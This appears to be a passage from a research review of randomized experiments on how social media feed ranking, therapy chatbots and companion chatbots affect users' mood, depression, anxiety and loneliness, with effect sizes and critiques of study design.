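In other experiments, researchers pay some participants to stay off a platform, then ask everyone directly how they feel. The largest is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

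Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The average change across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

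An earlier experiment by two of the lead researchers, published in 2020, found a somewhat larger improvement among 1,637 Facebook users. The average improvement across seven earlier experiments, including that one, was 0.11 SD, but most of those experiments were small.

Ranking could have a larger effect on mood than these results show, because leaving a platform removes its good effects as well as its bad ones, and these partly cancel out. For example, if contact with friends raises someone's mood by 0.10 SD and the ranking lowers it by 0.16 SD, leaving will improve their mood by only 0.06 SD.

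People who left one platform kept using others. The Facebook group spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined, and the Instagram group's total barely changed. Some of the time went to TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which rank their content too. The experiments therefore mostly compare one platform with its competitors.

They also measure only the effects of ranking for engagement. A feed designed to change a user's mood might change it more. The results do suggest that the net harm was small. Five more weeks on Facebook probably worsened participants' mood by less than 0.1 SD on average, compared with what they would have done instead.

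### Changing the order of posts

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to keep the platform the same and change which posts people see. Milli and colleagues came close in February 2023, when they collected the ten tweets that the ranking put at the top of each user's feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The 806 Twitter users in the study rated how each tweet made them feel.

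The ranked tweets increased people's anger by 0.27 SD, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 SD. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three feelings to fall, because companies test whether changes to a ranking bring users back.

Users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 SD), but the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (−0.18 SD). The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. These tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's selection did. One drawback was that the tweets this feed left out were mainly political ones from the other side.

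These ratings measure reactions to single tweets, and anger at one tweet may be gone by the next. They also come from a survey, in which people had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 X users. The users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed. The table shows the effects with 95 percent confidence intervals.

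| Change to the feed | Anger | Sadness | Calm and excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | No significant change |
| Hostile posts added | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) | No significant change |

If the ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, a 5-point change would be 0.2 SD, slightly more than the fall in stress after a minute of slow breathing in the Graz trials. This is rare direct evidence that software can make people feel worse as well as better. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

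The surveys appeared near where a hostile post was, or would have been without the intervention, so the results mostly reflect immediate reactions. This may explain why adding a few posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The day after the experiment ended, the researchers asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, and found no significant differences.

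A short-lived effect changes a person's average mood very little. The median participant spent 19 minutes a day on the feed. If anger is 0.2 SD higher during that time and for two hours afterwards, average anger over 16 waking hours is 0.03 SD higher.

Neither change measurably affected how much people used X or how often they shared posts, although a larger study might detect small differences. A company might therefore reduce this kind of anger without losing much engagement. Stanford (2025) reports that the researchers are looking into similar changes to improve mental health.

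The largest and longest re-ranking experiment found no effect on wellbeing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some of the rankings favored compassionate or thoughtful posts, and one added news from reliable sources. People answered wellbeing questions, such as how often they had felt cheerful or calm. The experiment detected a change of 0.027 SD in hostility between parties, so it could probably have detected an effect on wellbeing that was not much larger.

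The new rankings made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse (−0.038 SD), mainly because of two versions, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have replaced ones people valued.

Ranking could still affect wellbeing despite these results. The researchers designed the rankings to reduce political hostility, not to improve mood, and they could change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

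### Heavy and vulnerable users

Feeds could strongly affect a minority of people even if the average effect is near zero. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), people describe "mood swings" as their feeds jump from happy moments to messy breakups. One person often sees a "heavy video" about mental health on first opening an app and says it affects their "whole mood" for the day. These accounts can't show how common such effects are, and people may be wrong about what caused their mood, but the effects they describe are much larger than 0.06 SD.

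Allcott and colleagues found that the effects of leaving didn't differ significantly between heavier and lighter users, or between people who started in a worse or better mood. In their 2020 experiment, however, leaving Facebook had helped people more if they felt worse at the start. Among the four age and gender groups in the new study, the largest effect was 0.111 SD, for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This fits a common concern about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences among the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

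Comparing the heavier-using half of users with the lighter half could also miss a large effect on a few people. Suppose leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.5 SD for 5 percent of users, all of them heavy users, and by 0.037 SD for everyone else. The overall average would still be 0.06 SD, with an improvement of 0.083 SD in the heavier half and 0.037 SD in the lighter half. Given the study's margin of error, the researchers would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference.

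The study may also have missed some of the people whom feeds affect most. It included only adults willing to leave for $25 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed it.

### Years of exposure

Many people have used these platforms daily for a decade or more, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. In the carry-over model used for the stress exercises, brief changes in mood stop adding up within about a week. Under that model, years of exposure matter only if a feed also changes something lasting, such as a person's friendships, sleep or choice of accounts to follow.

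There is some evidence that ranking changes whom people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. Turning off the ranking therefore doesn't undo all of its effects, so experiments that turn it off may underestimate its total influence. Milli and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed.

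The six-month experiment is better suited to finding gradual effects. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so an effect that builds up over that time should have appeared, though slower effects might not have.

Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations. According to Allcott and colleagues, the effect of leaving Instagram for five weeks was about 17 percent as large in this age group. This comparison doesn't show how much of the rise Instagram caused, because five weeks without it is very different from growing up without it, and much else changed over those years.

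### When everyone uses the platform

In all of these experiments, one person's feed changes while most of their friends' feeds stay the same. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay may miss news and invitations. If the whole group quit, they might find other ways to keep in touch, and quitting could then help each of them more than the experiments suggest. It could also help them less if Facebook was what kept the group together.

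Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005 is the closest thing to a test on whole groups. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is about 40 percent larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, though the difference could easily be due to the younger users or the very different product. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the ranking of posts can't explain the harm.

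Ranking could have a larger effect when it applies to everyone, because each person would also see posts from friends whose moods had changed. The 2012 Facebook experiment allows a rough estimate. If the software left out half of the positive posts, the share of positive posts in the feed fell from 47 to 31 percent, or by about a third. The users' own positive words fell by only 2 to 3 percent. People's posts therefore changed at most 0.08 times as much as the posts they saw. Call this ratio c. If everyone's feed changes, each round of posts influences the next:

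total effect = direct effect × (1 + c + c² + …) = direct effect/(1 − c)

With c = 0.08, the total effect is only about 9 percent larger than the direct effect. This estimate uses words as a proxy for mood and covers a single week.

The calculation also leaves out people who change their posts to reach a larger audience. The tweets that Twitter's ranking favored expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than recent tweets from accounts people followed. That gives people who want attention a reason to write angrier posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes only a few readers' feeds can't measure this effect, because it gives writers no reason to change their posts.

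Some effects may be visible only across a whole platform. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching individuals to a chronological feed did not significantly change their hostility toward the other party. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* analyzes the debate as a whole and finds that a chronological feed makes it less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. A similar analysis of mood would require regularly surveying a whole community before and after its platform changed the ranking for everyone.

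## Chatbots built to relieve depression and anxiety

A notification is a weak way to influence someone's mental state, because it contains only a sentence or two written in advance and the user may never see it. A chatbot can respond to every sentence the user types. One conversation can last an hour, and a series of them can deliver a whole course of therapy, with exercises, homework and a discussion of how the homework went. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), the psychiatrist Michael Heinz imagines a chatbot that accompanies patients while they do what their therapist assigned, such as facing something they fear.

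A chatbot can adapt with every reply, but it uses different information from what a wristband provides. Software can use passive sensing to decide when to step in, even if the user hasn't thought of asking for help. A chatbot without sensors has only what the user writes, so it gets no information while the user stays away. However, Wang and colleagues' results with diary entries suggest that text is a better guide to mood than sensor data.

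Older chatbots are mostly scripted, meaning they follow decision trees and give replies their designers wrote. Generative chatbots use a large language model to compose each reply.

### Therabot

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. They recruited 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and received a daily prompt to use it. They kept access for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 were on a waiting list (National Elf Service, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*).

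For each reply, the software sent the language model instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The developers had trained the model further on therapy dialogues that experts had selected.

The table shows the average change in depression on the PHQ-9. The last column gives the difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which was about 6 points.

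| Time since start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 points | 0.58 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 points | 0.62 |

Therabot's published effect sizes for anxiety are 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. They may use a different denominator from the effect sizes for depression, so they don't necessarily mean that Therabot helped more with anxiety.

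Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages on 24 different days. The software therefore chose more responses per person than HeartSteps did in its first trial, which had 210 decision points. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* gives the average time as 6.18 hours, which is about 15 minutes per day of use, or about seven 50-minute therapy sessions in total. It is also as long as 370 of the one-minute exercises in the Graz trials.

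People on the waiting list also improved, by 43 percent as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53 percent as much after eight. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, but this before-and-after figure doesn't subtract the waiting list's improvement. If both groups started with the same level of symptoms, access to Therabot accounts for 24 to 29 percentage points of that fall.

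Using a waiting list as the comparison probably inflates the difference between the groups too. Psychotherapy's effect on depression is a third smaller when it is compared with usual care instead of a waiting list. If the same were true of Therabot, its effect would fall from 0.58 to about 0.38. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health recommends that future trials use an active control.

The treatment also wasn't purely automatic, because staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Dartmouth says more trials are under way. But Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so replication by researchers without a stake in it would be valuable.

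### A null result among new and expectant mothers

A larger and longer trial of another generative chatbot found no improvement in depression or anxiety. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports that Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a chatbot called Rosie, and half joined a monthly children's book club.

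After 12 months, depression scores were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (95 percent confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). In the chatbot group, 98.4 percent of participants asked at least one question, so low uptake doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect. But they earned 50 cents for each question, up to $45, so some may have asked questions to earn the money.

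Most participants felt fairly well at the start. Their median score on the PHQ-9 was 3 out of 27, so at least half of them couldn't have improved by 3.5 points, which was Therabot's advantage over the waiting list. Rosie also had a different purpose, which Nguyen et al. (2024) describe as giving mothers health information, not therapy. Finally, the book club was a stricter comparison than a waiting list, because its participants could choose to have contact with the research staff.

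The trial nevertheless makes it unlikely that the chatbot reduced depression by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD) on average. The SD, inferred from the width of the interval for depression, is about 4 points. A smaller benefit, close to what many mental health apps achieve, remains possible.

Chatbots may still help new mothers who have symptoms. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes a trial of 184 women who had screened positive for depression or anxiety within six months of giving birth. Those who used Woebot, a CBT chatbot, for six weeks improved much more than those on a waiting list. The two trials differ in participants' symptoms, chatbot content, comparison group and length, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

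Heavier users of Rosie had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than lighter users. People who worry more probably ask more questions, so the difference doesn't show that talking to Rosie made them anxious.

### A lasting effect in Mexico

The largest of these trials found a smaller benefit than the Therabot trial but followed people for much longer. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress, recruited through Facebook and Instagram. They gave 983 free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a CBT-based AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The other 981 had to wait six months for access.

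In the app group, 87 percent downloaded Mindsurf. The average woman used it for 242 minutes over six months, mostly near the beginning. The table compares the effects with the decline in use. Positive numbers mean the app group was better off.

| | After 1 month | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Women using the app that week | 56% | 10% |
| Effect on depression | 0.31 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Effect on anxiety | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
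| Effect on wellbeing | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Effect on stress | 0.30 SD | 0.15 SD |

The effect on depression was about 1.5 points on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Angelucci and colleagues say Therabot had a similar effect, also 1.5 points, but the changes in the Therabot trial imply an effect of 3.5 points.

The benefit at six months is some of the best evidence that software can have a lasting effect. In the carry-over model used for the stress exercises, a benefit disappears within days of the last exercise. Mindsurf's benefit remained after nine in ten women had stopped using the app, so something else must have changed. Women in the app group reported still using techniques the app had taught them, such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines. They also slept about 10 minutes longer a night over the six months. They were 5 percentage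 points more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, but Angelucci and colleagues estimate that this accounted for at most 5 percent of the improvement in mental health.

Mood on a particular day was more closely linked to use of the app. Each week, the women chose a happy, neutral or sad emoji to describe how they felt. The share choosing the happy emoji was 10 percentage points higher with the app in the first week and about 20 points higher in weeks four to six. The difference then shrank but never disappeared.

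Angelucci and colleagues also tested whether continued access helps. After three months, they randomly extended access for half of the app group and ended it for the other half, who kept only the mood diary. The extension added 68 minutes of use but no detectable benefit. This is weak evidence that longer access doesn't help, partly because only 22 percent of the app group was still active at three months, as Zijtregtop reports in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*. Even if every minute helped equally, 68 more minutes would add about 0.08 SD, which is less than the margin of error of roughly 0.14 SD for a comparison of this size.

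The main comparison is with women who got nothing, and it tests the whole app, so the chatbot's share of the benefit is unknown.

In the trial, severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common with the app, and severe anxiety 2.3 points less common, so the chatbot probably didn't make a sizable group of women much worse. A few women could still have become worse, because improvements in others would have offset their decline in these figures. Mindsurf's developers restrict the chatbot to topics related to mental health, and other software checks the conversations for signs of acute distress, so the result may not apply to a chatbot without these safeguards.

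### Pooled results

On average, therapeutic chatbots have a small effect on depression and a smaller, less certain effect on anxiety. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pools 15 studies and separates scripted from generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a newer analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT. Positive numbers in the table favor the chatbots, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

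| Analysis | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues | Generative | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Yesil | Generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | CBT-based | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

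The estimates for depression correspond to between 1.2 and 2.3 points on the PHQ-9. They are close to the effect size of 0.28 that Linardon and colleagues found for mental health apps in general, so chatbots have not proved much more effective on average. Therabot's larger effect may be due to its design, its more severely ill users or the comparison with a waiting list.

One possible reason for the weaker results on anxiety is that therapists often treat it by having patients face what they fear, which is hard to do while typing at home. Publication bias may also make the effect look stronger than it is. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* pooled 15 trials and found no significant effect on generalized anxiety after correcting for this bias.

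Generative chatbots have no clear advantage over scripted ones. Du and colleagues' estimates of their effects are higher but extremely uncertain, and the newer estimate of their effect on depression is slightly lower than the one for scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable effects on depression for chatbots that select their replies from a database.

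Results also differ widely from one generative chatbot to another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials and found an average effect of 0.30 on depression, anxiety and similar problems. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. The average is therefore a poor predictor of any particular chatbot's effect.

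The quality of the evidence is another problem. Of the 20 trials in Yesil's summary, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two a low risk. A more cautious statistical method widened the interval for depression to include zero.

Few trials use an active control. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* pooled trials with university students. Compared with groups that received little or nothing, the chatbots had effects of 0.41 SD on depression and 0.44 SD on anxiety. Only two comparisons tested a chatbot against another conversational program, and they showed no reliable difference in depression. The confidence interval extends more than half an SD in both directions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

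People already waiting for a therapist may gain less. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of 76 patients on a therapy waiting list in London's public health service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points in patients who had the chatbot Wysa and 2.59 in those who didn't. But 30 of the 76 dropped out, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit.

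### The gain from adapting within a conversation

All of these effects reflect both the therapy's content and the chatbot's ability to adapt. To measure the gain from adapting, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot with and without one source of information, such as sleep data from a wristband or a memory of earlier conversations.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compares three groups over three weeks. One used a generative chatbot designed for a short form of therapy, another used ChatGPT, and the third used neither. Depressive symptoms fell more in both chatbot groups than in the third. Both chatbots can respond to every sentence, so comparing them tests the value of a therapeutic design, not of adapting.

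Comparing generative with scripted chatbots is more relevant, because a language model can fit its reply much more closely to what the user has just written. In Du and colleagues' analysis, generative chatbots reduced depression by 0.14 SD more than scripted ones did. But this difference comes from separate trials with different participants, and chance could easily explain it.

Sensors might do little to improve the timing of support, because users already partly judge for themselves when they need it. In the Mexican trial, 37 percent of sessions began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., and most users opened the app at irregular times. If people turn to a chatbot when they feel bad, support already arrives at roughly the right moment. Sensors could help more with people who withdraw when their mood drops, because these people might not open the app at all.

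A trial with fairly few people could test whether giving a chatbot the user's recent sensor data improves mood. Each day, the software would decide at random whether to share the data, then ask about mood after the conversation. By the formula used for learning algorithms, detecting a momentary gain of 0.1 SD takes about 3,136 conversations. If each person used the chatbot for 24 days, as with Therabot, about 130 people would be enough. The chatbot's memory is harder to test this way because its benefits may build up over weeks, so detecting a gain of the same size would take a conventional trial with thousands of people.

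### Human therapists as a benchmark

Psychotherapy shows how much a skilled person can relieve someone's symptoms through conversation when both want that result. For depression, Cuijpers and colleagues report average effect sizes of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care, or about 5.4 and 3.6 points on the PHQ-9. These averages may be too high. Angelucci and colleagues cite estimates of 0.60 from the trials with the least bias, 0.47 after correction for publication bias, and 0.22 in an older analysis of CBT.

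They conclude that Mindsurf's effect of 0.29 SD on overall mental health is comparable to that of psychotherapy. This is generous, because Mindsurf's users were compared with women who got nothing, while some of the psychotherapy figures come from stricter comparisons or are corrected for bias. When psychotherapy is compared with a waiting list, its average effect is about three times as large as Mindsurf's and 1.6 times as large as Therabot's after four weeks. Some of that gap may exist because people who see a therapist are often more severely ill and have more room to improve.

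Trials that randomly assign people to a chatbot or a therapist avoid this problem. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 university students to an AI program, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell more in the AI group than in the other two, and the advantage remained three months later. The AI also reduced depression compared with the waiting list.

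ReachMD describes a trial with the same three groups and 995 students, in which anxiety was again lower with the AI than with group therapy. The two reports may cover many of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Group therapy is also a limited stand-in for one-on-one therapy, because the students share the therapist's time, while each chatbot user has the conversation to themselves.

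## Randomized trials of everyday and companion chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship. Most users had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Unlike therapy chatbots, these have no course of treatment to finish, so people may go on using them for years.

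### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to talk by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, and to discuss a given personal topic each day, a given non-personal topic each day, or anything they liked. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people.

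Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Each of the three voice or text conditions had about 327 people, so the margin of error for comparing two of them is about 0.15 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores. The trial could have missed small differences. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been otherwise.

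*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which combines the trial with data from ChatGPT's ordinary users, reports a more favorable result for voice. People who used it had better emotional wellbeing than people who typed, after the analysis controlled for time spent with the chatbot. But this adjustment weakens the randomization, because voice itself can affect how long people talk. For example, an attractive voice might keep lonely people talking for an hour, while only the loneliest people type for that long. Among people who stayed an hour, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if voice did nothing for loneliness.

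### What heavy use can and can't show

Fang and colleagues did not randomize how much people used the chatbot, but those who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. In the combined analysis, the heaviest tenth of users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people.

Heavy use could cause these problems, or people who already have them could use chatbots more. Even a weak tendency for lonelier people to use chatbots more can produce a large gap between the heaviest users and the average. Suppose chatbots have no effect, and loneliness has a correlation of only 0.2 with use. The heaviest tenth of users are about 1.75 SD above average in use, so they would be 0.35 SD lonelier than average (0.2 × 1.75). Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes part of this gap, but not the part that comes from events during the month, such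 as a breakup that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot.

Surveys of companion users have the same weakness. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) links companionship use to lower wellbeing, especially when use is intense, but measured both at the same time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing later, apparently because these users had less contact with people. Knowing that the use came first strengthens the case that it lowers wellbeing, but a third factor could still cause both.

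Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and warned against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could explain them.

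The direction of the link also varies between studies. In a seven-day experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent a companion chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness (p = 0.046). These participants also chose how much to write, so the correlation doesn't establish that more use helps.

Randomly giving some heavy users a daily limit would directly test the effect of heavy use, much as the Facebook experiments tested that platform's effect by paying people to leave it. None of these trials did this. Their results mostly concern use of five to ten minutes a day, so they don't show what happens to someone who talks to a companion for three hours every night.

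### Changing how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues randomized the chatbot's manner instead of the amount of use. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, which is a direction in these numbers that makes replies more or less relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

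new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it jokes, expresses simulated emotion, refers to experiences it never had and shows a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used λ rather than written instructions because users can override instructions in conversation, and because it is hard to specify exactly half as much warmth in words. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed more relationship-seeking in proportion to λ, and its replies lost little coherence.

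In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with downloadable weights, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

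| Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) | When people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 (5.4 to 9.5) | After each conversation |
| Mood | +2.5 points out of 100 (1.4 to 3.7) | After each conversation |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 | Weekly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points out of 100 (3.2 to 8.5) | At the end |
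| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | At the end |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | At the end |

The emotional health measure combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and the social health measure combines loneliness and social connection. Warmth made the conversations more pleasant and made people want more of them, but it had no detectable effect on how they were doing after a month.

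Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie some way above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the most attractive dose.

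In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came because people grew to like the formal versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the study ending.

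Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as happens in some addictions. They classify 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependence because their wanting rose while their liking fell. Chance alone could produce a share that large. If the individual trends were pure noise, with liking and wanting each equally likely to rise or fall, about 25 percent of participants would fit the description. The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more fitted the description (p = 0.025, one-sided test for an increase).

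### Why the better mood didn't last

The mood benefit also shrank. Mood after conversations declined by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking versions and by 0.04 with the others. If both declines were steady, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions fell from about 3.3 points in the first conversation to 1.8 in the last.

These figures can roughly test the carry-over model used for the stress exercises. In the last two weeks, the advantage averaged about 2.1 points, or 0.11 SD if mood ratings have an SD of 20 points. With conversations on five days out of seven, the model predicts that average mood would be 0.11 SD higher if half of each lift remained the next day, and 0.03 SD higher if a tenth did. The interval for emotional health excludes a benefit above 0.05 SD, so only the 0.03 SD prediction fits. Symptom questionnaires may respond less than mood ratings do,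 but the result suggests that most of the lift from a pleasant chat is gone by the next day.

The topic of conversation had a small effect, in an unexpected direction. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). To see whether emotional conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had one conversation and returned a month later. The emotional group was no better or worse off than these people (0.01 SD), and the political group was better off (0.09 SD). The published interval for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it probably contains an error, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. The comparison still suggests that emotional conversations didn't help, rather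 than that they did harm.

Unlike the therapy chatbot trials, this trial also tested adaptation, by comparing the same model with and without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants easily noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100 when it was on and 33.0 when it was off. But it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their emotional and social health. Since half of the participants had each version, the margin of error for emotional health should again be about 0.05 SD. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked for advice daily for five days, either from an ordinary model or from one given their earlier conversations or survey answers. Personalization changed how they sought advice and shared information. Neither trial's model chose replies based on what had improved that person's mood before, so the trials don't rule out a benefit from that kind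 of adaptation.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Studies of companion chatbots fairly often report short-term relief, but the evidence that they reduce loneliness lastingly is mixed. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a positive result for Replika, a popular companion app. But in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the people playing games, which counts against the idea that the chatbot had satisfied their need for company.

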